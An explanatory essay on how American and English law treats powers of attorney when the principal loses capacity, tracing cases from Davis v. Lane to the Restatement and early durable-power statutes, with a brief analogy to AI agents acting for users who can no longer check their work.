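# Durable and springing powers of attorney when the principal can no longer supervise the agent, and the comparison with AI agents

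## Principals, agents and the loss of capacity

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act for them. Older texts call the agent an "attorney in fact", though the agent need not be a lawyer and is often a spouse or grown child. Some people sign one for convenience, for example so that someone can sell their house while they are abroad. Many others sign one because they may someday lose the ability to handle money. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Publishes Guidelines for Financial Caregivers* reports a statement by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that, around 2013, about 22 million people aged 60 or older had used a power of attorney to name someone to make financial decisions for them.

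Suppose that Martina Roe, a 74-year-old widow, signs a power of attorney that gives her son Juan authority over her bank accounts and her house. (The names come from the CFPB's guide *Help for agents under a power of attorney*; the rest of the story is invented.) For some years she reads the monthly statements, asks about payments she does not recognise and sometimes tells Juan to do something differently. Then she develops dementia. She can no longer follow a statement, and on bad days she does not remember signing the power of attorney. Juan still pays her bills and signs as the CFPB recommends, with his own name followed by "as agent for Martina Roe", and the bank still accepts his signature.

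Juan may be doing the job perfectly, but Martina can no longer instruct him, check his work or dismiss him, and he still has authority to act for her. This is the oversight gap, in which an agent's authority continues but the principal can no longer check or correct the agent's work or revoke the authority. It raises the questions of whether the authority should survive and, if so, who should take over the checking.

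AI agents now raise the same questions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts or money to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking travel or paying a firm's suppliers. Like a principal, the user grants the access, sets the aims and can later withdraw the access. The user may also lose the ability to judge the agent's work while the agent still has access.

Only powers over property are at issue here. Medical decisions have their own documents and their own statutes, and NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) excludes them. (NCCUSL is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt.)

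### What makes someone an agent

American lawyers usually start from section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, and its Restatements set out judge-made law in numbered rules that courts often follow. Under section 1.01, agency requires both the principal and the agent to show that they agree to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must act loyally and for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job.

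If any of these parts is missing, the relationship is not agency. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (roughly its lead drafter), illustrates this in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) with *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 US Supreme Court case. California's voters had ended same-sex couples' right to marry, a federal court had found the measure unconstitutional, and the state's elected officials declined to defend it. The measure's sponsors tried to appeal instead, calling themselves agents of the state. The Court disagreed because the sponsors "answer to no one". Nobody could tell them what to argue, and they owed the people of California no fiduciary duty.

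The principal keeps this control after she signs. She can give new instructions once the agent has started work, and the agent must interpret every instruction in light of what she wants now, even if she wanted something else when she signed. Seavey wrote in 1920, in a passage that Meiklejohn quotes in the *Indiana Law Journal*, that the principal is "the dominus", or master, for as long as the agency exists. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal, in contrast to fiduciaries such as trustees, who act as substitutes and pursue the beneficiary's best interests.

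Juan fitted that description well for the first few years, but he has fitted it badly since Martina developed dementia. She may still have the legal right to control him, but she cannot use it, and she may have no current wishes about her investments for him to interpret. He still differs from the sponsors in *Hollingsworth* because he owes her loyalty and used to take orders from her. But he now answers to almost no one from day to day, which puts him uncomfortably close to their position.

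An agent's authority can be actual or apparent, and an agent can have one kind without the other. An agent has actual authority when the principal has given it and not withdrawn it. The Restatement's test is whether the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act. An agent has apparent authority when he can bind the principal because an outsider reasonably relies on the principal's words or conduct.

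Suppose Martina, while she is still well, tells Juan on a Monday that he is no longer her agent. His actual authority ends at once because he has notice of the revocation. On Tuesday he pays a roofer $4,000 from her account at the bank. Martina gave the bank a copy of the power months ago and asked the staff to deal with Juan, and nobody has told them about the revocation. Juan therefore has apparent authority for the payment, so it binds Martina as far as the bank is concerned, and her complaint is against Juan. To avoid this, the CFPB advises a principal who revokes a power to tell the people and businesses the agent was dealing with.

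A principal who had presented someone as her agent may still be liable to outsiders who did not know of her incapacity, even though the incapacity had revoked the agent's authority. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal-information site, cites the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879) for this rule.

### What counts as incapacity

Section 102(5) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act defines incapacity in practical terms, as an individual's inability to manage property or business affairs. The inability must have one of two causes. The first is an impaired ability to take in and weigh information, or to make or communicate decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance". The second is absence, because the person is missing, in detention, or outside the United States and unable to return. NCCUSL explains in its comment that it dropped the older word "disability" because a disability does not necessarily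 prevent someone from managing property.

Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a prisoner of sound mind can be "incapacitated". Read literally, the Act ends a non-durable power when the principal is stranded abroad, which may be when she needs an agent. States can change the text when they adopt it. The Code of Virginia's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, as it stood in June 2026, covers people who are missing or stranded abroad but not people in detention.

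Virginia kept the words on technological assistance unchanged, and the NCCUSL comment does not explain them. On the natural reading, capacity depends on what a person can do with her aids, so someone who cannot see print or speak has capacity if she follows her accounts with a screen reader and gives her decisions through a speech device. It is less clear how much further the words extend. A screen reader gives Martina the information and leaves her to weigh it. A program that went through the statements and gave her a conclusion would do some of the weighing for her, and the definition does not specify where assistance stops.

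People usually lose capacity gradually, and for some purposes before others. The Restatement of 1958 treated capacity as something a principal either had or lacked, and took no position on temporary incapacity. *Diminished Client Capacity*, an article on lawyers' ethics, calls this the "cliff approach". Under section 3.08 of the Restatement of 2006, by contrast, a principal's loss of capacity "to do an act" ends the agent's actual authority to do that act. Martina could lose the capacity to sell her house, which requires weighing offers, taxes and where she would live afterwards, but keep the capacity to pay a gas bill. Under an ordinary power, Juan would then lose his authority over the sale but keep it over the bill.

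A principal's capacity can also fluctuate. The CFPB warns family agents of this and tells them to keep asking what she wants even after it is clear that they must decide for her. Whitton (2007), a law professor and the reporter for the 2006 Act, notes in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* that the decline is often gradual, and that signing a power of attorney does not reduce the principal's authority to run her own affairs. For years, Martina and Juan may both be able to write cheques on the same account, while Martina's judgement is good on some days and poor on others.

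Even mild cognitive impairment can significantly affect an older person's ability to handle finances and detect fraud, according to the CFPB statement in National Mortgage Professional. If that is right, Martina may lose the ability to check Juan's work well before any doctor would find her incapacitated, even though that finding is meant to mark when her oversight ends.

### Guardianship, and why families avoid it

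If Martina had signed nothing, Juan would have had to ask a court to appoint a guardian to manage her affairs once she was incapacitated. Many US states call this person a "conservator" when the task is managing property. According to CFPB's *Managing someone else's money*, the appointment gives the guardian both the power and the duty to make financial decisions for the other person.

Families have good reasons to avoid the proceeding. It takes time and money, and Whitton quotes the legal scholar Marshall Kapp on the "administrative and emotional turmoil" it causes, often with little real protection in return. A judge must also rule on the person's capacity, and someone with partial capacity may lose legal rights that she could still exercise. A power of attorney needs no such ruling, and Juan can take over only as much as Martina's condition requires.

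In exchange, guardianship provides supervision, since the guardian answers to the court. Whitton doubts that this supervision is always effective, because some states require very little reporting from guardians and many courts lack the money to monitor them. But power of attorney statutes, Whitton observes, generally provide for no monitor except the principal. They are based on the premise that a person with capacity can choose somebody she trusts, so nearly all of Martina's protection depends on a choice she made years before the trouble started.

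### Ordinary, durable and springing powers

Powers of attorney differ in what happens to them when the principal loses capacity. An ordinary power ends, for reasons to do with the principal's control over the agent. A durable power continues, because legislatures changed the common-law rule. Under the 2006 Act, every power of attorney is durable unless its text expressly provides otherwise. A springing power takes effect only when a later event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. Usage varies, and Meiklejohn applies "durable" both to powers that survive the loss of competence and to powers that begin with it. The table separates the two kinds because the difference matters for supervision, and it assumes that incapacity triggers the springing power.

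| Kind of power | When authority begins | What incapacity does to it | Who can supervise before incapacity | Who can supervise after incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At signing, unless the document sets a later time | Ends it | The principal | Nobody needs to, once the authority has ended |
| Durable | At signing, unless the document sets a later time | Leaves it in force | The principal | A court, if someone petitions; a guardian, if a court appoints one |
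| Springing | At incapacity | Starts it | Nobody; the agent has no authority yet | The same as for a durable power |

Martina's durable power took effect at signing, so she had several years to watch Juan work and could have dismissed him. Under a springing power, his authority would have begun only when she became incapacitated, and she could not have supervised him unless she recovered.

The possibilities in the last column are weaker than they look. The 2006 Act lists the people who may ask a court to review an agent's conduct, and it makes the agent accountable to a guardian if a court later appoints one. Both routes depend on somebody outside the arrangement noticing a problem and going to court. In its comments, NCCUSL accepts that an agent will probably exercise authority when the principal cannot monitor him, and gives this as the reason the Act includes minimum duties for agents.

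The ordinary power is the only one of the three that closes the oversight gap. It does this by ending Juan's authority, so Martina's bills go unpaid until a court appoints somebody to pay them. But under section 3.08 of the Restatement, her loss of capacity ends his actual authority only when he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it. With a slow dementia this may take a long time, and until then Juan can still sign for his mother even though she cannot check what he signs.

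## Why the common law ended an agent's authority when the principal lost capacity

Judges made the rule that an ordinary power of attorney ends when the principal loses capacity. The Superior Court of New Hampshire, then the state's highest court, considered the question in 1839 in *Davis v. Lane*. Chief Justice Parker found no earlier decision that settled it, so he reasoned from the nature of agency, and courts elsewhere later adopted his reasons.

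### The note that Mrs. Foss gave away

Meiklejohn's *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (1986) recounts the case of a principal named Foss, whose wife had general authority to do business for him. Lane owed Foss $50 on a promissory note (a signed promise to pay), and Foss owed Prescott $46. Foss then fell unconscious, and nobody expected him to recover. While he was unconscious, Mrs. Foss gave Lane's note to Prescott, who in return released the $46 debt and signed a note of his own for the remaining $4 or $5. Mrs. Foss and Prescott both knew of Foss's condition. Lane, who may not have known any of this, paid Prescott. Foss died without waking, and Davis, the administrator of his estate, sued Lane for the money.

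Lane's defence was that he had already paid Prescott. It could succeed only if Prescott had owned the note, which depended on whether Mrs. Foss still had authority to transfer it. In the first *Davis v. Lane* opinion (1836), Judge Upham ruled that a person without authority cannot transfer a note by handing it over, even if the debtor then pays innocently. If Mrs. Foss had no authority, Lane would have to pay the estate and try to get his money back from Prescott. Three years later Parker held that her authority had ended, or at least been suspended, when her husband lost all ability to judge or act for himself. The estate won its final judgment in 1841.

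The exchange looks fair to Foss. His estate gave up a claim for $50, was freed from a debt of $46 and gained a claim for roughly the difference. He may have wanted it, since his sons testified that he had spoken of letting Prescott have the note as security. Parker, in the last *Davis v. Lane* opinion (1841), replied that Foss had never acted on this intention and so had authorized nobody. He added that even a real authority to hand over the note would have lapsed once Foss was insensible and everyone at the exchange knew it. The rule therefore applied however well Mrs. Foss had acted for him.

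### Three arguments for ending the authority

Lane's side argued that a general authority could be ended only by an express revocation or by an event, such as death or bankruptcy, that passes the principal's property to somebody else. Parker conceded that insanity, unlike death and bankruptcy, leaves the property with the principal. He still thought that the authority had to stop, and gave three arguments.

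The capacity argument starts from the idea that whatever an agent does in the principal's name is legally the principal's own act, so the agent can do nothing in the principal's name that the principal could not do himself at that time. Foss could not have made a contract on his deathbed, so his wife could not make one in his name.

Under the will argument, the principal is also the person who makes the contract. Making a contract takes an act of will, so when an agent makes one under a revocable power, the law attributes the will to the principal. An unconscious man has no will, and Parker thought it "preposterous" to pretend that he does when the people dealing in his name know that he is insensible.

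The supervision argument has more steps:

1. A principal who has given a revocable authority has the right at all times to supervise the agent and to dismiss him.
2. Because he could dismiss the agent and does not, the law treats his silence as a choice to keep him.
3. A principal who has lost the power to judge or will anything cannot dismiss anyone, so his silence is no longer evidence of a choice.
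4. If the authority continued, it would therefore rest on no present consent. If the insanity was permanent, an authority that he gave on the footing that he could withdraw it would also have become irrevocable.

Parker concluded that the authority must stop, at least until the principal recovers.

### A sleeper, a sailor and a man in a coma

Most agents spend much of their time acting without supervision. Three men might each give an agent an ordinary power to sell a warehouse. One is now asleep, one is at sea for a year, and one is in a coma and not expected to wake. At common law, the agents can sell for the first two men but not for the man in the coma. Some of Parker's arguments, taken literally, would not produce this result.

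| Question | Asleep | At sea for a year | In a coma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: could he make the sale himself, if he were in the room? | No, until somebody wakes him | Yes | No |
| Will: does he will this sale now? | No | No, if he has not heard of it | No |
| Supervision: can he still judge the agent's work and decide to dismiss him? | Yes, when he wakes | Yes, though his letter may take months | No |
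| Does the agent's authority continue? | Yes | Yes | No |

The capacity argument can account for the sailor, because the words "if he were in the room" set distance aside. The sleeper is harder to account for. He cannot sign a deed while asleep, yet his agent keeps his authority. Seavey, whom Meiklejohn cites on this point, wrote that a principal can go to sleep without depriving his agent of authority. It seems right to reply that a sleeping man keeps his legal capacity because he can wake and attend to the matter, but "capacity" then means something close to the ability to return to the decision, which the supervision argument already relies on. The capacity argument also leaves it unclear why the principal must have capacity when the agent acts, instead of only when he signs the power. His presence at the sale is already a legal fiction, and a legislature could extend the fiction to his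 capacity, as many later did for durable powers.

The will argument is the weakest. If it requires the principal to have a present wish for this particular sale, it ends the authority of nearly every agent whose principal is asleep or out of touch. If the general wish formed at signing is enough, the man in the coma had one too. Saying that the original wish continues until the principal changes his mind separates the two cases only because the sleeper can still change his mind and the man in the coma cannot, which is the supervision argument again.

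Only the supervision argument gives the right answer for all three men, though the sailor puts it under some strain. In practice nobody may look at his agent's accounts for a year. If supervision meant actually checking the work, his authority should lapse as well. But the sailor keeps his judgement. He can set limits before he leaves, ask a friend to inspect the books, write from the next port and hold the agent to account when he gets home. If he does none of this, it is still fair to infer that he is content to keep the agent. The man in the coma cannot form a view about the agent at all, and a faster postal service would not help him. (The users of AI agents are usually awake and reachable, like the sailor, and what some of them lack is the ability to judge the work.)

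The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) gives the modern statement of the idea in comment f(1) to section 1.01. A principal keeps the right to control his agent even if he doesn't use it or is far away, like the sailor at sea.

The sailor and the man in the coma also accepted different risks. The sailor knew that he was going away and roughly for how long. Meiklejohn points out that anyone who appoints an agent accepts some risk, since perfect control is probably impossible, but he doubts that a principal ordinarily accepts the risk of becoming mentally unable to control the agent.

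The case is harder if the sailor is shipwrecked on an island and cannot send a message. His judgement is sound, so Parker's reasoning leaves his agent's authority in place, but his warehouse is as exposed as the other man's. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act includes missing people in its definition of incapacity, evidently giving more weight to the exposure than to the soundness of the principal's judgement.

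Sleep and coma also differ partly in length, so it is unclear how to treat a few hours of delirium. According to Meiklejohn, the Restatement of 1958 made an exception that preserved the agent's power during "very brief periods of insanity". He sees the sense in this, because such an episode hardly changes the principal's control over the agent. But he would not adopt the exception, partly because a court would struggle to weigh one short lapse against all the other risks the principal took on.

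### When the principal agreed in advance

A principal might know that he will one day be unable to supervise his agent and want the agent to continue anyway. The supervision argument is weaker in this case because the principal has consented to the agent acting unsupervised. Common-law courts still would not let the agent continue.

In *Fischer v. Gorman*, a 1937 South Dakota case that Meiklejohn describes, a woman signed deeds giving her property to two neighbours who were her friends. She kept the deeds and told her maid to deliver them once the maid learned that she could not recover. Some months later she had a stroke. The maid delivered the deeds the next morning, and the woman died that afternoon. There was no evidence that she had changed her mind, and there was some testimony that she still cared for her friends after the stroke. The court held that the deliveries had no effect. It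 reasoned that she would have had to understand, at the time of delivery, that she was giving up all her property and would not get it back even if she regained her health.

This protected her chance to reconsider but defeated what she almost certainly wanted. Meiklejohn accepts that result. He thinks courts should enforce the appointment of an agent whom nobody can effectively supervise only if the principal made it with standard formalities, much as they require formalities for a will. Formalities make people stop and think, and they leave evidence of what was decided, while a spoken instruction to a maid does neither.

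A California court was equally strict in 1934. An 87-year-old man had authorized his son to run his business until the final distribution of his estate, which plainly covered any incapacity before his death. When the man became incompetent, the court still upheld an order that kept the son away from his father's property.

### Why Parker spoke of suspension

Parker wrote that insanity operates as "a revocation, or suspension for the time being" of the agent's authority. The supervision argument explains why he used both terms. A principal who recovers can once again judge the agent and dismiss him. If the principal shows no sign of wanting to do so, his silence again indicates consent, and the court can treat the authority as having been suspended, without requiring him to sign a new power.

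The same reasoning applies to what the agent did in the meantime. If Foss had woken up, learned of the exchange with Prescott and raised no objection, a court could have inferred that he approved it. This later approval, called ratification, makes an unauthorized act binding. An estate may also be able to ratify. Lane's side suggested in 1841 that Mrs. Foss had done so on her husband's behalf by becoming his administrator and keeping Prescott's small note. Parker thought that collecting on the note might have been ratification, but that merely keeping it would not.

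### Powers coupled with an interest

One kind of power, a power "coupled with an interest", survived the principal's insanity and even his death. The holder of such a power has his own property right in the thing it concerns. Suppose a borrower transfers a warehouse to a lender as security and gives him power to sell it if the debt goes unpaid. The lender sells in his own name and to protect his own money.

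None of Parker's arguments applies to such a sale. The lender is not performing the borrower's act, so it does not matter whether the borrower could have made the sale or wanted it. The borrower also loses no right to supervise or dismiss the lender when he becomes insane, because he never had one.

The case is more doubtful when a borrower gives the lender an irrevocable power as part of a security, but the lender has to exercise it in the borrower's name. The supervision argument again does not apply, because even a sane borrower could not have stopped the lender. The capacity argument still has some force, since the act is formally the borrower's. Parker left the question open. He noted that in *Hunt v. Rousmaniere* the borrower's death had ended a power of this kind because nobody can act in a dead man's name, and that this reason would not apply to a man who was insane but alive. He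 suggested that a borrower who had no right to interfere when sane might have no right to rely on his insanity either. An Illinois court took much the same view in a 1926 case that Meiklejohn cites. A debtor had given his creditor a power to "confess judgment", which means to admit the debt in court on the debtor's behalf, and the power survived a formal ruling that the debtor was incompetent.

### Whether a court must first find the principal insane

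Ten years before *Davis v. Lane*, a New York court had reached nearly the opposite result. In *Wallis v. Manhattan Co.* (1829), a bank depositor gave someone a written power of attorney and then became insane. When the agent tried to withdraw the balance, the cashier knew of the insanity but did not raise it as an objection. He offered to pay if the agent left the original power of attorney with the bank, and the agent refused. After the depositor recovered, he sued for his money with interest from the date of the agent's request. Whether he was owed the interest depended on whether the agent had still been entitled to request the money.

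The court held that he had. It thought lunacy could revoke a power only after an inquisition, the formal legal inquiry into whether someone was insane. It considered any other evidence unsafe for establishing a fact with such wide effects, particularly because insanity is often temporary.

The rule in *Wallis* has the advantage that families and bank cashiers, who are poor judges of sanity, can act on the power until an official finding exists. But it also lets an agent keep his authority over the property of someone whom everybody knows to be insane, as long as nobody starts proceedings. The supervision argument does not justify this, because a principal loses the ability to supervise when he becomes ill, however long the inquisition takes. Meiklejohn suggests that the judges in *Wallis* thought the agent's act had to be either completely effective or completely ineffective. If they had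 considered anything in between, they might have reached the same result by treating the depositor's lawsuit as a ratification of the agent's request.

Chancellor Kent, whose *Commentaries* were a standard American treatise, preferred the *Wallis* rule, but New York judges later rejected it in *Merritt v. Merritt* (1898). Hannah Merritt had given her son George a power of attorney in 1871. Twenty years later he used it to mortgage her property to a man named Post for $25,000, which paid off a mortgage he had made in her name the year before. The defence argued that she had wholly lost her mind by then and that Post knew it, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence.

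Justice Rumsey, writing for the appeal court, ordered a new trial. He quoted Parker's three arguments at length and called the reasoning "unanswerable". He held that someone who knows the principal is insane gains no more by dealing with her agent than by dealing with her directly. If Post had dealt with Mrs. Merritt in person, he could at most have recovered money he had advanced in good faith for her benefit. The case returned to the appeal court in 1899. According to Meiklejohn, the judges then said that the mortgage would be enforceable if it was proved that the lender had not known of her condition and had paid the full sum.

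### Incapacity that nobody noticed

Prescott knew that Foss was unconscious, which made *Davis v. Lane* a relatively easy case. Parker said that an outsider who did not know of the principal's incapacity might still hold the principal to the deal. In modern terms, the agent would have apparent authority. Parker reasoned that an express revocation would not affect an outsider who had not heard of it, and that insanity should not have a greater effect than the principal's own decision to revoke.

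Other authorities stated a harsher rule. Mukatis (1983), in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, describes as "frequently cited" the common-law rule that a permanent loss of capacity ends the agent's authority automatically, whether or not anybody knows of it. The Restatement of 1958 similarly equated incapacity with death, according to *Diminished Client Capacity*, so the agent lost both actual and apparent authority and everything he did afterwards was void. Meiklejohn doubts that the decided cases required so severe a rule. He reviewed the decisions Mukatis cites to show that a court's declaration of incompetence ends the authority regardless of notice, and found that some depended on other facts, some were irrelevant, and one supported the opposite conclusion. In that case, a Florida court in 1967 protected a bank that had let a wife empty an account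 under her power of attorney about two weeks after a court had declared her husband incompetent.

When a principal's incapacity is discovered only after the agent has acted, someone who did nothing wrong may have to bear a loss. In three well-known cases, a different party bore the loss each time.

In *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), the principal had to pay for goods his agent ordered after he became insane. Nunn, while sane, had led a tradesman named Drew to expect that he would pay for what his wife ordered on credit. After Nunn became insane and entered a mental home, his wife ordered boots and shoes and did not pay for them. When Nunn recovered, Drew sued him and won. Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, shows that the three English appeal judges agreed on little beyond the result. Lord Justice Brett thought that the insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when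 two innocent people suffer from a third person's act, the loss should fall on the one whose representation caused the trouble. Lord Justice Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because Nunn was liable either way until Drew had notice of the insanity. Lord Justice Bramwell held that insanity short of dementia did not end the authority at all. The judges could not have made Mrs. Nunn pay, because a married woman then had no capacity to make contracts.

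In *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), the same appeal court put the loss on the agents. Toynbee, who was expecting a defamation suit, instructed a firm of solicitors to defend him and then became insane. Unaware of this, the solicitors accepted the writ and filed a defence. They told the other side when they learned the truth. The court held that their authority had ended when he became insane, and ordered them to pay the costs that the plaintiff had wasted. It relied on an older rule that anyone who professes to act for another impliedly promises that he has authority to do so. An agent who breaks this promise has to pay even if he does so innocently. One of the three judges agreed only "reluctantly, and not without doubt".

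In 1965 Lionel Campbell gave his son a universal power of attorney. On 9 December 1976 a cerebral haemorrhage left Campbell incompetent. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a "flower bond" with a face value of $200,000, probably for about $155,000. Flower bonds sold well below face value because they paid low interest, but an estate could use them at full face value to pay federal estate tax. Campbell died on 2 January, and his estate owed $103,219 in tax. The Treasury refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the son's authority had ended when his father became incompetent, the day before the purchase. In *Campbell v. United States* (1981), the Court of Claims ruled for the estate, which saved about $20,000 by Meiklejohn's estimate.

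The court reasoned that nobody had declared Campbell incompetent and that his condition might still have been reversible, so the purchase was voidable, meaning that Campbell or his successors could have cancelled it but the Treasury could not. The court did not decide what would happen if the purchase were made long after the principal fell into a coma, by which time somebody could have had a guardian appointed. This limit fits the supervision argument quite well, because under it an unsupervised agent can act only for about as long as it takes to find another supervisor.

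### Attempts to reconcile the cases

*Drew* and *Yonge* are difficult to reconcile, because neither the tradesman in *Drew* nor the solicitors in *Yonge* knew of the insanity, yet only the agent in *Drew* could still bind her principal. Higgins blames the judges' vocabulary. He separates an agent's authority, which is a matter between agent and principal, from the agent's power to bind the principal to outsiders. An agent can lose the authority but keep the power, a situation most lawyers call apparent authority. On this distinction, the agent in *Drew* kept her power whether or not her authority had ended, while the agents in *Yonge* lost both.

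Several textbooks explained the difference by saying that Nunn had held out his wife as his agent, while Toynbee had not held out his solicitors. Higgins thinks this cannot be right, because Toynbee had written to the plaintiff's solicitors telling them who was acting for him. The textbook explanation would mean that a principal is bound when he holds out an agent by conduct but not when he does so by letter.

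His own solution is to ask whether an insane person could have done the same thing himself. Under English law, an insane person can make a binding contract with someone who is unaware of the insanity, so Mrs. Nunn could still bind her husband to pay for boots. An insane person cannot conduct a lawsuit without a court-appointed guardian, so Toynbee's solicitors could not conduct one for him. Like Parker's capacity argument, this makes the agent's power depend on what the principal could do, but it leaves many transactions valid. The rule is clear, but it does little to address the loss of supervision, since Nunn could not check his wife's orders and Toynbee could not check his defence.

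Higgins would also shift some of the loss afterwards. An agent who knew of the insanity would have to reimburse the principal for anything beyond the benefit the principal received. An agent who had to pay an outsider could recover from the principal up to the value of that benefit. An outsider who knew of the insanity would bear his own loss.

Meiklejohn cares more about whether anyone has a good reason to enforce the deal than about what the agent could do. He would have courts look first for a valid ratification, then ask whether the outsider knew or should have known of the incapacity. If so, only the principal's side may cancel. If not, the bargain should bind neither side until a court has considered its fairness and how far either side has relied on it. On this view, the flower bond cases came out correctly for reasons the judges barely discussed. The prices were almost certainly fair,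 the sales were complete, and neither the buyer's family nor the seller wanted to undo them. Meiklejohn objects to the wider rule in *Campbell* because it would hold an innocent seller to a bargain that the principal's family could still cancel.

His approach protects incapacitated people from bad bargains better than a rule based only on what the outsider knew, but it is less predictable. A bank deciding today whether to rely on an agent's signature can't easily predict whether a judge will find the transaction fair years later.

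### Later doubts in England and the rule of 2006

English judges have since become less sure of *Yonge*. Watts (2015), in *Contracts Made by Agents on Behalf of Principals with Latent Mental Incapacity*, argues that even a principal who lacks capacity can generally give an agent actual authority to make contracts, as long as the agent is and remains reasonably unaware of the incapacity. He explains that the law can be stricter about death because death is unambiguous, so it makes some sense for it to end an agent's authority whether or not the agent has heard of it. Incapacity is harder to recognize, and an agent can miss it even when talking to the principal every week.

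In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015), a client lost capacity while her solicitors were pursuing her negligence claim. The Court of Appeal held that her contract with the solicitors survived but, as Watts records, left open whether her incapacity had ended their authority.

Section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement lets the agent keep his actual authority until he has notice that the principal's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapacitated. The termination also takes effect against an outsider who has notice of either fact. "Notice" includes having reason to know, so an agent cannot keep his authority by avoiding the principal's doctor. The section partly revives *Wallis* by making a formal finding one of the two facts that can end the authority.

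Section 3.08 would probably have changed some of the old results. Mrs. Foss would still have lost her authority, because she knew that her husband was not expected to recover. Toynbee's solicitors would have kept theirs until they learned that his insanity was permanent or that a court had declared him insane, so they would not have had to pay for acting when they did not know he was ill. Unless a court had declared her husband insane, Mrs. Nunn would also have kept her authority, even though she knew that he was in a mental home. He recovered, so his loss of capacity was not permanent.

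Parker would have suspended an agent's authority during any complete loss of mental power that both the agent and the outsider knew about. As section 3.08 is worded, a coma from which the principal may wake does not interrupt the authority. An agent under an ordinary power can therefore keep selling an unconscious principal's property as long as doctors think the principal may wake and nobody goes to court.

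## Durable powers, which continue after incapacity

The common-law rule ended an agent's authority at about the time the principal began to need the agent. While Martina was well, she could pay her own bills, and Juan's authority was a convenience. Once dementia stopped her from paying them, an ordinary power would lapse and the family would have to ask a court to appoint a guardian. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, calls the common-law power "useless as a tool for disability planning". Between 1954 and 1984, every American state changed the rule by statute.

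### Managing without a durable power

Guardianship was the general remedy, and Boxx describes it as cumbersome, intrusive and expensive. She cites the estate-planning writer Ralph Engel, who in 1972 put the cost of setting one up at $10,000 or more, not counting the cost of maintaining it.

The private alternatives were more limited. Martina could have put her property into a trust for somebody else to manage, but in a 1963 report the National Council on the Aging judged trusts impractical for people without considerable assets. Juan could have become her "representative payee", receiving her Social Security benefits and spending them on her behalf, but he would have had no authority over her house or savings. She could also have made him joint owner of her bank account. But when she died, the law would have presumed that the balance was his, whatever her will said, and any other children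 would have had to dispute that.

None of this suited people who had lost only some of their abilities. The 1963 report found that old people's difficulties with money were a matter of degree, but the law offered only all-or-nothing solutions. The American Bar Association's property and probate section had already heard two papers on the problem, one of them called "The Not-Quite Incompetent Incompetent". At the section's request, NCCUSL set up a committee in 1957.

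### Virginia's sentence

By then Virginia had already enacted a solution in a single section of its statute book. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (1954), approved on 5 April, let a power of attorney survive incapacity if it stated that it "shall not terminate on disability of the principal" or used other words showing the same intention. The agent's acts during the incapacity then bound the principal as fully as if she had been well. If a court later appointed a guardian, the agent had to account to the guardian, who could revoke the power.

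The legislature kept the common-law rule for anyone who omitted the sentence. It did not require a judge, a witness or a public filing, and it did not limit the property involved.

A sentence of this kind would have changed the outcome of some of the old cases. If Foss had signed a document containing it under a statute like Virginia's, his wife could have given Lane's note to Prescott while Foss was unconscious, and Foss's estate would have had no claim against Lane. The 87-year-old Californian who wanted his son to run his business for the rest of his life could also have arranged this, because a written statement of that intention was enough under the Virginia Act.

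### The model of 1964

NCCUSL's committee was much more cautious. Its Model Special Power of Attorney for Small Property Interests Act (1964) offered a cheap alternative to guardianship for people living on small incomes such as pensions. Delaware enacted a version ten years later. If Martina had lived there, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter I, Title 25, Delaware Code* would have required the following:

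1. Martina writes the power of attorney. It has to state the yearly income it covers and describe the property, with an estimate of its value.
2. She signs it in front of a judge and asks him to approve it, and Juan agrees to serve. The judge makes whatever inquiries he thinks appropriate. He may approve only if he is satisfied that Martina reasonably understands what the power is for and that Juan is a suitable person to hold it. They can do all this informally in the judge's chambers.
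3. The original goes to the clerk of the court. Certified copies go to the recorder of deeds in Martina's county and in any other county where Juan may deal with her land.
4. Juan can then sell, mortgage or manage her property without asking the court again, unless the document says otherwise. The judge can order him to account at any time, and he must also account when his authority ends.

Any power that went through this procedure survived the principal's incompetence, even without a sentence about disability. But the judge could approve it only if it was limited to property worth at most $60,000 or to a yearly income of at most $10,000. If Martina's property or income later grew too large, a judge could end the power.

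Boxx takes these restrictions as a sign that the drafters were tentative. They hoped that the judge would already know the principal, which she calls "quaint". A judge in a large city would have had to decide whether Juan was suitable after a short conversation. The drafters also could not agree on how strictly to hold agents liable, so they offered legislatures three versions. Delaware chose a lenient one. Unless the document said otherwise, an unpaid agent was liable only for losses he caused through intentional wrongdoing, gross negligence or fraud.

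Even under this Act, no one would have routinely checked Juan's work. The judge met him once and had no duty to call him back, but the court had the document on file, so at least one person outside the family could find out that Juan held the power and what property it covered. Under Virginia's Act, Martina could have kept her power of attorney in a drawer, and only the people Juan showed it to might have known of it.

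### The warning about large estates

The 1964 drafters explained in a comment that they had limited the size of the estate to keep the procedure simple and inexpensive. If the Act covered property of any value, they wrote, it would need "extensive safeguards and more detailed and complicated procedures", and the added expense would defeat its purpose.

The cost of guardianship partly supports their reasoning. Engel's $10,000 was a sixth of the largest estate that Delaware's Act covered, so the owner of such an estate had a strong reason to avoid the proceeding. The same sum would have been less than 2% of a $600,000 estate, though a larger estate would probably have cost more to administer. As an estate grows, court supervision costs a smaller share of it, and a dishonest agent has more to steal.

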